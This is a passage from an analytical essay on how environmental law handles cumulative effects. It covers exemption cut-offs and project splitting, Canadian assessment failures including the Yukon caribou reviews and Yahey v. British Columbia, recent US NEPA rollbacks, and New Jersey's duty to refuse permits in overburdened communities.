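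The court's approach gets the direction right, but the court gave no formula, so a developer cannot know in advance whether a contribution is small enough to disregard. Fixed cut-offs exist largely to provide that certainty. The consequences are also milder than in the Netherlands, because Californian officials may approve a project with significant effects if they study them, reduce them where feasible and justify the decision.

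### Size limits and split projects

Some exemptions depend on a project's size rather than its estimated effect. These are easy to apply, but they encourage *project splitting*, in which a developer divides one large project into parts that are each small enough to escape assessment. Separate developers building small projects near each other can produce the same result without intending to avoid the rules.

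Both problems arose in *Commission v Ireland* (C-392/96), which the EU Court of Justice decided in 1999. Ireland required no assessment for peat extraction below 50 hectares or for new forests below 70 hectares. The Court objected that a limit based on size alone ignores location. A small plantation on a rare bog may do more damage than a large one on ordinary farmland.

It also found that Ireland had done nothing to prevent splitting or to take account of cumulative effects. Five landowners could each plant 60 hectares side by side and create a 300-hectare forest without an assessment. Peat extraction had become mechanised and much more intensive, and bogs were disappearing, yet no peat project had undergone an assessment.

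The Court held that a country may not set a limit so high that it exempts practically all projects of a certain type, unless those projects, taken together, are unlikely to have significant effects. The Dutch government had to show something similar twenty years later. An official defending a limit has to examine the combined effects of everything below it.

Austria required an assessment of certain airport expansions only if they would add at least 20,000 flights a year. In a 2013 case about Salzburg airport, the Court said that when a national limit is incompatible with EU law, the authorities must check for themselves whether a project is likely to have significant effects, and assess it if so (WLR Daily's *Salzburger Flughafen GmbH v Umweltsenat* (2013)).

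### Fine particles in the United States

American air regulators use *significant impact levels* to decide when a company's pollution is too small to need a full analysis that includes other sources. In 2010 the EPA set these levels for fine particles (those up to 2.5 micrometres across). In ordinary areas the daily level was 1.2 micrograms per cubic metre, compared with a national daily limit of 35.

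If the air contained 20 micrograms, a factory that added one could hardly cause a violation. If it contained 34.5, the same factory would cause a violation by pushing it to 35.5, even though its contribution would still be below the significant impact level. The environmental group Sierra Club challenged the rule, and EPA conceded that it was too rigid because it left permit officials no discretion to demand a full analysis in such cases. In *Sierra Club v. EPA* (2013), a federal appeals court struck down that part of the rule but did not decide whether EPA could set significant impact levels at all.

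EPA returned to the idea in 2018 with guidance that permit officials need not follow. It kept the daily level of 1.2 micrograms and justified it on statistical grounds. Air quality varies over time even if nobody builds anything, and a change within that variation is hard to tell from chance. This reasoning resembles Petersen's argument about nitrogen and has the same weakness when several factories pollute the same air. The practical difference is that American officials can now consider how close the air is to the limit and ask for more information.

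### What makes a cut-off defensible

A regulator can defend a cut-off if there is room left under the limit, if somebody counts the exempt cases, and if the exemption can end before those cases use up the room. Suppose large users of the river hold permits for 30 of the 40 units. The authorities keep 4 units as a margin and reserve 6 for people who take no more than 0.1 units each, which is enough for 60 exempt users. Each has to register, which takes a few minutes and requires no study. When 50 have registered, the authorities announce that the exemption will close to newcomers after ten more.

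The Dutch programme had a register and automatically lowered its cut-off, but much of the room it counted on for more pollution was only forecast. Ireland set size limits without a check on the combined total. EPA's 2010 rule worked where the air was clean, but officials could not set it aside where pollution was already near the limit.

If the river is already overdrawn, the authorities have to create room before they exempt anyone. They might buy out 10 units of existing use, leave 7 in the river so the fish can recover, and allow 3 for small newcomers. If they admit the newcomers first and the buyout then fails, the river will be more overdrawn than before.

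Nobody can register every wood stove or every car, so officials sometimes have to estimate the number from sales or surveys. These estimates are good enough if officials repeat them regularly and leave a margin for error.

Ending an exemption is hard because people build barns and take out loans relying on it. If the authorities close it only to newcomers, existing holders keep their exemption and any mistake in the original calculation remains. If they withdraw it from everyone, they penalise people who obeyed the rules, as happened to the Dutch farmers. A regulator can reduce the problem by granting exemptions for a fixed period, say ten years, so small contributors know from the start that they may later need a permit.

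## Why project-by-project assessment has failed

Exempt projects can do harm together because nobody studies them. But harm has also built up from projects that officials did study, under laws that required them to consider the combined effect. Some of the best-documented cases are Canadian.

### What reviewers found

The early results of Canada's legal requirement were poor. In 2001 Baxter, Ross and Spaling reviewed 12 Canadian cumulative assessments. According to Duinker and Greig's summary, the assessors defined the scope of their studies badly, their analysis and follow-up were weak, and their methods differed too little from ordinary project assessment.

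*Mining, Caribou, and Impact Assessment in Unceded Kaska Dena Territory, Yukon* (Cameron and Doyle, 2026), a larger and more recent review, found similar problems in 92 assessments completed between 2006 and 2024. Ninety were for mineral exploration and related work, and two were for mines. The study area covers about a quarter of the Yukon and is home to 11 herds of woodland caribou, all of which federal law lists as at risk. An assessment board studies each project and recommends whether it should proceed, and then the Yukon government decides. The board recommended approval for 88 of the 92 projects, and the government approved every project on which it issued a decision.

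A high approval rate doesn't prove that assessment failed. Some exploration may do little harm, and companies may drop their worst ideas before applying. Cameron and Doyle also left out applications that companies withdrew before the board reported, some of which it might have rejected. But the board found that 73 of the projects overlapped with caribou habitat, and it predicted significant adverse effects from 71. It still recommended nearly all of these because it thought the companies could reduce the harm enough, though it acknowledged that there was no evidence that such measures worked.

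The study covers one industry in a region where the Kaska First Nations dispute the government's authority, so its figures may not hold for the rest of Canada. But the problem extends to another part of the Yukon, the Kluane region, where Drukis (2017) used documents and interviews to investigate why assessments of cumulative effects on wildlife were rare despite a legal requirement.

Research from other countries is broader but less direct. In *Trends, Issues and Insights in Cumulative Effects Assessment*, Blakley and Russell (2019) reviewed 171 academic papers published between 2008 and 2018. They concluded that the concept was still not well understood and that practitioners in many regions needed clearer laws and guidance. They also warned that the academic literature may make practice look worse than it is, because much good practical work appears only in government and technical reports.

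### Duinker and Greig's six problems

When Duinker and Greig described what was wrong with Canadian practice in 2006, they drew on about twenty years of researching, teaching and carrying out assessments. They had not reviewed a formal sample, and they said that this was a key reason why they gave few examples of bad practice. They named six problems:

1. Assessors start from one project, which often adds only a little to the total stress on an animal population. They may also be unable to find out what other companies plan to build. Duinker and Greig knew of assessors who could not obtain these plans and did not want to invent the details, as happened with the Cheviot mine in Alberta.
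2. The applicant wants approval and usually does only the work needed to get it. It can also fairly ask why it should study the effects of projects that somebody else may build later.
3. Nobody knows where most response thresholds lie, and the assessors of a single project can't do the research to find out.
4. Assessors treat cumulative effects as a separate subject. They complete the ordinary assessment and then add a token chapter. But fish near a new power plant have to cope with its water intake, its warm discharge, pollution from upstream and weekend anglers all at once.
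5. Many practitioners don't understand cumulative effects well enough to analyse them. In Duinker and Greig's view, they lack the skill to model how several activities act on the same valued component.
6. Assessors handle future projects badly. They look only a few years ahead, consider too few kinds of activity, and try to predict the single most likely future when they should compare several.

Baxter and colleagues complained that cumulative assessment was too similar to ordinary assessment, whereas Duinker and Greig complained that assessors kept the two separate. Both can be true, because an assessor can write a separate chapter on cumulative effects but still use the methods of the earlier chapters and examine only the effects of the one project.

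The applicant wants approval, which probably explains some of the other problems. A company in a hurry has good reason to choose a short period, leave out uncertain projects and keep the extra chapter brief. It doesn't need to mislead anyone, because the regulator may accept the result.

Duinker and Greig went further and argued that Canadian practice was doing more harm than good, because people might wrongly believe that somebody was managing cumulative effects. Their fear is reasonable, but they did not compare Canada with places that did not require cumulative effects to be assessed. The requirement also gave opponents grounds to challenge decisions. Duinker and Greig themselves mention two Alberta cases in which environmental groups successfully challenged federal decisions over their treatment of cumulative effects.

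### How small projects grow in the Yukon

Small projects are a particular problem because they often grow. Cameron and Doyle found project splitting in 40 of the 92 assessments (43 percent), at 13 of the 45 mining properties. They counted as splitting both separate applications for closely related work, such as a drilling site and its access road, and amendments that greatly enlarged a project.

At a property called Keg, the board first assessed exploration on 11 square kilometres. It wrongly concluded that the site did not overlap caribou habitat and so identified no effects on caribou. As soon as the company had its approval, it applied to add 589 square kilometres, and the government approved that too.

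Another property, 3 Aces, grew in four steps:

1. In 2011 the company got approval for exploration with 5 kilometres of new roads. The board considered the effects on caribou significant but manageable, partly because the company promised to hide the entrance and later restore the land.
2. In 2015 the company got approval for 15 kilometres of roads. The board did not consider their effects significant, because the roads were across a river from the public road and partly hidden from view.
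3. The company then got approval for a temporary bridge over the river, which connected its roads to the highway system. The board found that the effects of the easier access could be mitigated.
4. In 2016 the company got approval for another 30 kilometres of roads, which reached further into remote country.

The river had been a reason to approve the roads, and the bridge removed that reason. Yet no assessment covered the roads and the bridge together.

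The same thing can happen with time limits. In 2015 a company received permission to explore the Kudz Ze Kayah property for six months a year over five years. The board relied partly on the seasonal limit when it concluded that the disturbance to caribou was manageable. Within two years, the company had approval to work year-round for ten years.

The companies were not necessarily trying to evade the rules. A company can't describe a mine before it knows whether there is anything worth mining, and Cameron and Doyle accept that it may want to explore in phases. The problem is judging each phase separately. The Yukon's assessment law allows the board to combine related applications and to consider activities that are likely to follow, even if the applicant hasn't mentioned them, but the board often did neither.

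The board also left out neighbouring projects. In 2014 it assessed exploration at Fyre Lake, in the range of the Finlayson caribou herd, and calculated that the site took up 0.002 percent of an important habitat area. Its map showed the site as a small patch in a large empty space. When Cameron and Doyle redrew the map with government data, they found several active exploration projects and an operating mine in the same habitat area. The percentage was correct for the site's size but didn't show how much undisturbed land the caribou had left.

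Duinker and Greig recommended exempting many small projects from studying cumulative effects and making governments responsible for regional studies. The Yukon shows why the regional studies need to come first. Cameron and Doyle report that it has no working system for assessing cumulative effects across a region, so nobody adds up the effects of small projects unless the territory's assessment board does.

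### *Yahey v. British Columbia*

In northeast British Columbia, the cumulative effects of development became large enough to breach a treaty. The Blueberry River First Nations are an Indigenous community whose ancestors joined Treaty 8 in 1900. The treaty protected their right to hunt, fish and trap, except on land that the government "took up" for purposes such as settlement, mining or logging. Government negotiators also promised that Indigenous people would be as free to hunt and fish afterwards as if they had never signed.

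Significant oil and gas development began in the area in the 1950s and accelerated when new drilling methods opened up the Montney, a vast gas field. Hamilton and Ettinger, in *Blueberry River First Nation and the Piecemeal Infringement of Treaty 8*, report that between 2012 and 2016 alone, officials licensed more than 2,600 wells and authorised more than 2,600 kilometres of roads, about 1,500 kilometres of pipelines and 9,400 kilometres of seismic lines, which are strips cleared to survey the rock below. Loggers also cut almost 300 blocks of forest.

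Blueberry sued the province in 2015. The court twice refused its requests to halt some or all new development until the trial. According to the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Agreement with BC aside, 1000s of gas wells await*, companies responded to the lawsuit with a surge of new proposals, which the province quickly approved. The trial took 160 days.

In 2005 Canada's Supreme Court held that taking up land infringes a treaty right only when "no meaningful right" remains. No single gas well does that much damage, so a First Nation that challenged one project at a time could expect to lose every case, even if the projects together left it nowhere to hunt.

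In *Yahey v. British Columbia* (2021), Justice Emily Burke of the Supreme Court of British Columbia considered the developments together. She held that the test was whether people could still exercise their rights meaningfully, not whether they could exercise them at all. The province could take up land, but not so much that the Blueberry River First Nations' way of life became impossible.

Burke relied on two measurements of the disturbed land:

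| Data | Within 250 metres of a disturbance | Within 500 metres |
|---|---:|---:|
| An atlas of industrial development, January 2016 | 73% | 84% |
| A joint dataset of the province and First Nations, September 2018 | 85% | 91% |

People often combine these figures and say that 73 to 85 percent of the area lay within 250 metres of a disturbance. The later dataset also counted trails, recreational sites and communities, so the rise from 73 to 85 does not measure two years of growth. Burke thought that the broader count and new development might both explain the difference.

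The province objected that the figures overstated the damage. It argued that not every disturbance harms wildlife or is permanent, and that people can still hunt in logged areas. The objection has some merit, because the method counts much more land than has been cleared. A seismic line 10 kilometres long may be only a few metres wide, but the method counts all the land within 250 metres of it, which is about 5 square kilometres.

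Besides the percentages, Burke relied on testimony from Blueberry members about their attempts to hunt and trap, and from wildlife experts about the state of the animals. Federal scientists had advised keeping at least 65 percent of a boreal caribou herd's range undisturbed, which would give the herd a 60 percent chance of sustaining itself. Government reports from 2009 and 2010 suggested that 79 to 93 percent of one herd's range within the claim area was already disturbed. The province could not easily call the data unreliable, since most of it came from provincial departments and the province's own witnesses had called it the best available.

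The judgment also explains how so many permits were issued. One ministry sold rights to underground oil and gas, and a separate body, the Oil and Gas Commission, issued permits for surface work. Each wrongly assumed the other was handling cumulative effects on treaty rights. A company could apply to clear land for one group of wells without disclosing how many it expected to drill there. The Commission's tool for checking the state of an area set no enforceable limit, and the Commission had never refused an application because of cumulative effects on treaty rights.

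Burke declared that the province had breached the treaty by permitting the cumulative damage, and that Blueberry no longer had enough suitable land to exercise its rights meaningfully. She also declared that the province could not continue to authorise activities that unjustifiably infringed those rights, but she suspended this declaration for six months so that the two sides could negotiate changes to the rules. She ordered them to work out timely and enforceable ways to assess and manage cumulative effects.

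The ruling may not help communities in a different legal position. Hamilton and Ettinger point out that it depended on the treaty's rule about taking up land, on spoken promises from the negotiations and on an unusual amount of development. A town without such a treaty might lose as much wildlife and have no similar claim.

### The 2023 agreement and its results

The province negotiated, and in October 2021 it agreed to give Blueberry $65 million for land restoration and related work, according to Bennett Jones' *Blueberry River First Nation Treaty 8 First Nations and Province of BC*. Williams' *British Columbia reaches deal with First Nations in Canada's Montney shale play* reported a freeze on new well licences in the province's part of the Montney, which lasted from the ruling until the two sides reached a fuller agreement in January 2023.

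Under the 2023 agreement, oil and gas companies together may disturb no more than 750 hectares of new land a year in the claim area (BOE Report, 2023). The agreement also protects more than 650,000 hectares from resource development, about 17 percent of the 3.8 million hectares that the ruling covered. It does not limit production, or activity on land that is already disturbed. According to the law firm Fasken (2023), the agreement includes a $200 million restoration fund, and the province made agreements with four other Treaty 8 nations at about the same time.

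The limit on new clearing is a real change, but it measures something different from the percentages in the judgment. If companies clear 750 hectares in one square block, about 1,040 hectares lie within 250 metres of the disturbance, including the block itself. If they clear 750 separate one-hectare squares, far enough apart that the surrounding areas don't overlap, the total is about 23,000 hectares. Both patterns use the same amount of the yearly allowance. Companies have a reason to keep new work together, since they can reuse disturbed land freely, and the Government of British Columbia's *Blueberry River First Nations Implementation Agreement Regulation* (2023) also provides for limits on linear disturbances.

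Permit approvals have resumed since the 2023 agreement. By Blueberry's count, reported by the local news site Energeticcity.ca, the regulator approved 1,779 applications in northeast British Columbia between the agreement and 2025, and 1,238 of them, nearly 70 percent, were in the claim area. Some critics had blamed Blueberry for holding up the industry. Blueberry replied in its *Update on the Implementation Agreement* (2024) that it had processed hundreds of permit referrals in recent months.

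The limit has also proved negotiable. In March 2025 the Blueberry River First Nations (2025) exempted six permits for the gas company Petronas from the cap in an area called the Gundy. According to CJDC-TV's *Blueberry River First Nations grants new disturbance cap permits to Petronas*, Blueberry rejected two other permits because its trapline holders raised concerns. Its council is also contesting a plan for the Gundy that an earlier chief signed, arguing that the plan removed the caps there and could allow almost unlimited development. The Government of British Columbia (2024) says the plan limits further development, and is testing it over three years.

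Blueberry therefore has more say over permits than before the lawsuit. But permit counts don't measure whether the disturbed land is recovering or whether members can hunt and trap more easily.

### Lack of knowledge, incentive and power

Some of these failures came from a lack of information. In the Yukon study, habitat data were missing or more than 25 years old for 8 of the 11 caribou herds. The board relied on maps that left out calving grounds because these were considered too extensive to map, so it had no systematic way to check whether a project would disturb caribou during calving, when they are most vulnerable.

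An Oil and Gas Commission report from the early 2000s showed British Columbia's officials that only 15 percent of Blueberry's core territory remained undisturbed in 1998. The province began developing a cumulative effects framework around 2010, but by 2020 it had completed only one assessment under it, on grizzly bears, and that assessment had no practical use in decisions. In *Counting Straws*, Olszynski concludes that the province had all the relevant data but did not try hard enough to use it.

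Olszynski argues that governments often refuse to work out how much development a region can bear because the answer would constrain them. That motive is hard to prove, but officials do sometimes turn down the chance to learn more. In 2019 the Yukon board recommended that the government study whether traffic on the road to a mining property would increase the hunting of moose and caribou. The government declined because it already monitored wildlife through surveys and hunters' reports. Such monitoring can detect a shrinking herd but may not show how much a particular road contributed.

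Governments that want development, like applicants, have an incentive to see it approved. Burke found that British Columbia's forestry rules aimed to maximise the harvest and replace natural forests with plantations. An official who followed those rules could still help destroy the habitat that Blueberry needed.

Others lacked the power to act on what they knew. British Columbia's forestry officials had no authority to manage cumulative effects. The Yukon board can only make recommendations, and it advised against three exploration projects because of the harm to caribou. The government approved one of them anyway, a road upgrade, but the company never completed the work. The other two companies withdrew before the government decided. One immediately reapplied without the planned road and was approved, and the other reapplied in November 2025. But lack of power does not explain everything,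 because the board could have combined split projects and often didn't.

### Whether better guidance and data would be enough

Many proposed remedies would keep project-level assessment and improve it. Baxter and colleagues wanted regulators to include cumulative effects in the instructions for each study, and assessors to look early for components under stress from several sources. They also wanted more follow-up and closer links with regional work. Duinker and Greig preferred regional assessment, but they also suggested training assessors to compare several possible futures and requiring companies to share their plans.

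Good data can help. Before the joint dataset of 2018, anyone counting the roads in northeast British Columbia had to search several departments' records and could not easily tell whether any were missing or counted twice. Consultants combined the records in about a year. An assessor with the combined records would have found it hard to present a new well as a small patch in an empty landscape. Some project assessments have also worked well, including the study of grizzly bears in the West Castle Valley.

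But Canada has already tried guidance and training. The federal agency issued the 1999 handbook and ran short courses across the country in the late 1990s. Duinker and Greig later found that practice was still weak. Twenty years later, Cameron and Doyle found assessments that omitted nearby mines even though the government's own data showed them.

The record doesn't prove that project-level assessment can never work. *Yahey* reached court because the damage was extreme, and Cameron and Doyle studied a region with a long-running conflict over mining. Researchers have less reason to write about places where assessment worked. None of these studies compares similar regions with and without better guidance, which would be a fair test.

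Still, a lack of guidance does not easily explain the cases in which officials had the information. Better maps might have corrected the mistake at Keg, but they would not have changed the outcome of the road upgrade, which the government approved after the board had identified the harm and advised against the project.

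## Who must assess the total and who may refuse a permit

Laws on cumulative effects can require officials to *describe* the total effect, to *take it into account* when they decide, or to *refuse* a permit (or cut existing uses) when the total is too high. People often confuse these three duties. In the Yukon, one body had to identify the harm to caribou and another decided whether to allow it.

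On the hypothetical river, an official with only the first duty must report that users already take the 40 units the fish can spare, but can then grant the forty-first permit. Under the second duty, the official must also explain why the permit is worth granting, and a sentence about jobs on the new farm may be enough. Only the third duty protects the fish, because it requires the official to refuse the permit.

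The laws described so far differ mainly in that last duty:

| Law | Describe | Take into account | Refuse or cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National Environmental Policy Act, under the 1978 regulations | Yes | Yes | No |
| Canada's 1992 assessment act | Yes | Yes | Refuse if significant harm is likely and the circumstances do not justify it |
| EU Habitats Directive | Yes | Yes | Refuse unless harm to the site is ruled out, with an exception for overriding public interest |
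| Daily loads under the US Clean Water Act | Yes | Yes | Cut discharges that need a permit, but not most farm runoff |

The Canadian rule shows how a duty to refuse can become, in practice, only a duty to give reasons. This can happen when officials may approve any harm that the circumstances justify and the law does not define what counts as a justification.

### The American retreat from describing the total

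The US government has changed the duty to assess cumulative effects several times since 2020. According to the law firm Van Ness Feldman, the first Trump administration issued a rule intended to drop the concept of cumulative effects and count only foreseeable effects with a "reasonably close causal relationship" to the project. The Council on Environmental Quality (2022) put cumulative effects back into the definition. In 2023 Congress amended the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which now requires agencies to assess the "reasonably foreseeable environmental effects of the proposed agency action" (Bipartisan Policy Center, *SPEED Act NEPA Redlines post amendments*, 2025). That phrase does not mention cumulative effects, so when the Council withdrew its regulations in 2025, it removed the government-wide definition that included them.

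In May 2025 the Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about a planned railway to carry oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. Opponents wanted the impact statement to cover the drilling the railway would encourage and the refineries that would process the oil. The Court held that the agency did not have to study these, because they were separate projects outside its authority. It also told judges to defer substantially to agencies on what a statement covers and in how much detail.

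Readers disagree about how far the ruling goes. *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (Bookbinder, 2026), a critical legal memo on a later bill, reports that the ruling eliminated the study of "indirect effects". But *How Federal Courts Set the Scope of NEPA review* (Waters, 2026) points out that the Court did not let agencies ignore a project's own effects merely because they happen later or farther away. Waters's reading is better, because a railway that pollutes a river and kills fish many miles downstream has still caused the damage.

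The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves interstate gas pipelines and gas export terminals, went further on 18 June 2026. In an order approving a gas project in Ohio and Pennsylvania, it said NEPA covers the effects of the project under review and not those of separate projects. Its chair, Laura Swett, said the commission would no longer "waste valuable staff and applicant time and money" on cumulative analysis the law did not require (Anchondo and Farah, 2026, *FERC slashes cumulative NEPA environmental reviews*).

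The change affects an industry with many similar projects close together. In the 14 months to October 2026, companies proposed expanding seven gas export terminals on the Louisiana and Texas coasts, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Federal Energy Regulatory Commission plans to weaken environmental reviews* (2026), from a campaign group's newsroom. The permit applications indicate that the expansions and their pipelines could damage hundreds of acres of coastal wetland. FERC has proposed letting some work at such terminals go ahead without separate authorization, either automatically or after 60 or 90 days' notice.

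The House then passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act by 249 votes to 176 on 1 December 2026 (Brown (2026), *Congress backs divisive reform to foundational environmental laws*), and President Trump signed it two days later (CBS News (2026), *What to know about the bipartisan permitting reform law*). According to Waters (2026), in *What NEPA reform could mean for habitat review*, the bill as introduced required agencies preparing impact statements to exclude effects related to separate existing or future projects. A list of later changes by the Democrats on two Senate committees, ENR and EPW, includes no change to that test. The bill as introduced also gave every agency 180 days to revise its procedures (Congressional Research Service (2026), *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026*).

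### What American agencies still have to do

Federal agencies still have to describe the foreseeable effects of the project they are reviewing, and those effects depend partly on what other people have already done. In Duinker and Greig's stream example, an agency that carefully reviewed only the second withdrawal would have to report that it will kill the fish, because the first has already taken so much of the water.

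The narrower duty can therefore cover the last contributor but not the earlier ones. It might not cover even the last contributor if an agency decides that the death of the fish is an effect "related to" the earlier project and leaves it out.

Other duties remain in force. FERC's order applies only to FERC, the Clean Water Act still requires states to calculate maximum daily pollutant loads for polluted waters, and California has its own environmental review law.

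The new law may also weaken the third duty, because cutting a total often means tightening permits that companies already hold. Bookbinder writes that, under the bill as introduced, the government could never make a project's federal permits more protective, whatever changed afterwards. Suppose the river has forty users and a drier climate reduces what it can spare from 40 units to 30. Under such a rule, officials could describe the shortage accurately but could not take back any units.

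Seventeen state attorneys general objected to that section of the bill. C2ES Action, a climate group that supported the bill, acknowledged in its letter *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026) that the states had raised "hard questions" and said it had hired a law firm to analyse them. In *The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, an open letter on the amended bill, environmental law scholars Camacho, Glicksman and colleagues (2026) also list "forever permits" first among twelve provisions they consider harmful.

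### The case for doing less analysis

Reformers complain first about delay. A White House analysis that Waters summarises found that, as of 2022, agencies took an average of about 4.2 years to prepare a full impact statement. The statements had grown from about 400 pages in the 1970s to roughly 1,700, including appendices. An unsuccessful lawsuit delayed a project by a median of 18 months, and a successful one added about two and a half years.

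The delays can harm the environment as well as developers, since transmission lines and wind farms need permits too. C2ES Action supported the bill because its modelling found that the bill would increase investment in clean energy and cut carbon dioxide from power generation. Camacho and colleagues reply that the most favourable modelling assumes gas exports 8 to 15 percent higher and does not count the emissions from those exports. If that is right, the modelling omits effects that occur in other people's projects, which is a familiar mistake in cumulative assessment.

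Both sides of the debate over NEPA can cite its litigation record. Agencies won about 80 percent of the NEPA cases that reached federal appeal courts between 2013 and 2022, according to a document submitted to Congress that Waters cites. Reformers can take this to mean that most challenges cause needless delay. But only about 39 cases a year reached those courts, and NEPA affects more than 100,000 federal actions a year, so fewer than one action in 2,500 produced an appeal. That rate suggests that routine decisions face little risk of an appeal, but it is a poor guide to the risk for a large pipeline, which is far more likely to end up in court.

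The White House figures don't separate cumulative analysis from the rest of the review, so they don show how much time dropping it would save. Dropping it could save years if disputes over it cause many of the lawsuits, but hardly any time if it takes up 50 of the 1,700 pages and agencies write it while they wait for other studies.

A stronger argument is that the analysis changes no decisions. The U.S. Senate's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026) makes explicit that NEPA requires a procedure but no particular result. Bookbinder, who opposed the bill, concedes that courts had become reluctant to cancel permits over a poor review because the agency would probably reach the same decision after a better one. If so, applicants pay for an assessment of the total that nobody has to act on.

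But people outside the agency can act on the information. Bookbinder notes that reviews gave environmental groups time to organise and inform the public. In British Columbia, officials issued permits despite the data on disturbed land, but the data helped the Blueberry River First Nations win in court. If the information changes no decisions, a legislature can add a duty to refuse permits as easily as it can abolish the duty to describe the harm.

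The reformers have a stronger case about who should do the assessment. If ten companies apply to build in one river basin, each pays for a study of the same river and has to guess at the plans of the other nine. A public authority could do a single study for all ten.

### Moving the duty from the applicant to an authority

Under the EU's 2001 directive on strategic assessment, the authority that prepares a plan must report on its likely environmental effects, consult the public, and take the results into account before adopting the plan. It must also explain how it took them into account. The directive does not require the authority to reject a harmful plan. A developer may still have to assess each project built under the plan.

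Other law therefore determines whether the assessment limits later permits. An official who grants permits must follow a ceiling in a land-use plan if national law makes the plan binding, but can depart from it if the plan is only advisory. In the Netherlands, the programme-wide nitrogen assessment affected permits for individual farms because the Habitats Directive prohibited granting them without a sound assessment.

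Skipping a strategic assessment can have more serious consequences than disregarding its findings. In a 2020 case about wind turbines beside a Belgian motorway (C-24/19), the EU Court of Justice held that Flemish rules on turbine noise and shadow should have had a strategic assessment. National judges could therefore annul a permit that relied on those rules, although they could keep it in force under strict conditions, such as when annulment would threaten the electricity supply. An authority that had done an assessment and then chosen lax rules would have been safer from this challenge.

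Canada's 2019 act lets the federal environment minister arrange a *regional assessment*, a study of existing or future activities across a region. Officials who later assess a project there must consider the study's findings, but they do not have to refuse the project because of them. The minister does not have to arrange a regional assessment, so regions under heavy pressure may go without one.

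The first such assessment, of exploratory oil drilling off Newfoundland, led to less scrutiny of single projects. After it ended in 2020, the minister exempted exploratory wells in the area from individual federal assessment if they met a list of conditions. The exemption is sensible if the regional assessment has established how many wells the area can bear. Without a limit, every well can meet the conditions while the total keeps growing.

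Nelson's chapter *Information* in *Regulating a Thousand Cuts* (2025) describes regional studies as a way to inform decisions on later projects. Nelson also warns that decision-makers may ignore what they learn about cumulative change unless the law counters this. One remedy is to write the response into the law beforehand, so that the regional study has an effect even if no official wants to act on it. For the river, the law could require officials to stop issuing permits when the flow falls below 65 units and to reduce existing permits when it falls below 60.

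### New Jersey's duty to refuse

New Jersey's Environmental Justice Law of 2020 imposes the third duty directly. It applies to eight kinds of facility, including landfills, incinerators, scrap yards, large sewage works and major sources of air pollution. The state's environment department must consider the existing burden on the neighbourhood when one of these applies for a permit in an *overburdened community*. This is a census block group, an area usually of a few thousand people at most, that meets at least one of three conditions:

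- At least 35 percent of households have low incomes.
- At least 40 percent of residents belong to a racial minority or a tribe that the state recognises.
- At least 40 percent of households have limited English.

These conditions describe the area's residents. Under its 2023 rules, the department separately measures pollution and other burdens using 26 indicators, such as fine particles, ozone, heavy traffic, contaminated land, flooding, lack of trees and unemployment. For each indicator, it compares the area with the county or state median for places that are not overburdened, whichever is lower. It then counts the indicators on which the area does worse.

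Suppose a neighbourhood does worse on 17 indicators, the comparison figure is 11, and a company wants to build a scrap yard there that cannot avoid bringing in more lorries. Even if the yard would meet every ordinary pollution standard, the department must refuse the permit unless the yard serves a compelling public interest in that community. Under the rules, jobs and other economic benefits do not count. In a neighbourhood that did worse on only 8 indicators, the same yard might get its permit.

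Under New Jersey's test, a heavy existing burden makes approval harder. The city in *Kings County* reasoned the opposite way, treating a power plant's emissions as less important because the air was already bad, and the California court rejected that reasoning.

Counting indicators is quick, but it ignores how bad each one is. A neighbourhood slightly above the median on 17 indicators scores worse than one with extreme pollution on 10, and lack of trees counts for as much as cancer risk from diesel exhaust. The hazard index for chemicals avoids this by measuring each exposure against a safe level, but unemployment has no known safe level and no common unit with ozone. Counting is a crude way to combine such different indicators, but it may be better than leaving most of them out.

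The law is more lenient towards existing plants. When a company applies to expand a facility, or to renew the permit for a major source of air pollution, the department can impose conditions but has no similar duty to refuse. An old incinerator can therefore keep running while the state refuses a permit for a cleaner new one, much as first-come, first-served water rights protect a river's earlier users. The duty to refuse prevents some new burdens, but the neighbourhood gets cleaner only if the conditions on existing plants are strict enough.

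The number of refusals is also a poor measure of the law's success. A company that expects a refusal may build elsewhere or never apply, and its decision will not appear in the department's records. Judging the law would require comparing where companies built and the quality of the air people breathed before and after it took effect.

### The information these laws need

How well a duty to refuse permits works depends on how good officials' information about the total harm is. Nelson argues that laws should require regulators to produce this information rather than rely only on what applicants submit. Information is one of four functions in Nelson's framework for regulating cumulative problems. The others are *conceptualization* (deciding what to protect), *intervention* (such as a limit or a refusal), and *coordination* among the bodies involved.

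Nelson divides the sources of harm into lawful regulated activities, unlawful ones, unregulated ones, and background effects that nobody can trace to a particular person. Permit files cover only the first. Suppose permits on the river add up to 30 units but a gauge shows that 42 are missing. Some farmers may be pumping more than their permits allow, some households may have wells that need no permit, and drought may account for the rest. Tightening the permits would not reduce those other losses, so officials also need inspections, a survey of wells and rainfall records.

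Different people have to collect these data. Companies know most about their own sites, but as Nelson observes, they usually don't report their own violations, so governments have to look for them, sometimes with help from volunteers. Companies may also resist sharing data for commercial reasons. Even when everyone cooperates, one agency may record water use monthly and another yearly, so someone has to make the records comparable before adding them up.

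Coordination also includes deciding who is responsible for acting. In British Columbia, two bodies each thought the other was looking after cumulative effects on treaty rights, and better data would not have corrected that misunderstanding. A law can prevent this by naming the body that must track the total and the body that must refuse permits, and by requiring the first to notify the second when the limit is near.

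The science is harder when the valued component is people's health, since residents may face pollution, poverty and heat together. The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, held a workshop on this in October 2024 to help EPA. According to the National Academies' *State of the Science and the Future of Cumulative Impact Assessment* (2025), the economist Janet Currie described a way to measure effects without tracing every cause. Fewer cars idled at toll plazas after Pennsylvania and New Jersey introduced electronic tolls between 1997 and 2001. Currie's team found from birth records that rates of premature birth and low birth weight nearby fell by about 10 percent.

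The study measured what happened when pollution from one source fell in places that also had other sources. It did not estimate the total harm from all of them, and it depended on a change that reached some places and not others. But it used existing government records, so the method costs much less than following thousands of families for years.

At the same workshop, the law professor William Boyd warned that cumulative assessment could make regulation even slower if agencies added it to the detailed risk assessments they already do. EPA has taken decades to assess some individual chemicals. Boyd and FERC's chair, Swett, both object to another layer of study, but Swett would drop the cumulative analysis, while Boyd would use simple triggers that let a regulator act before it has a complete assessment. New Jersey's count of indicators is close to what Boyd suggests.

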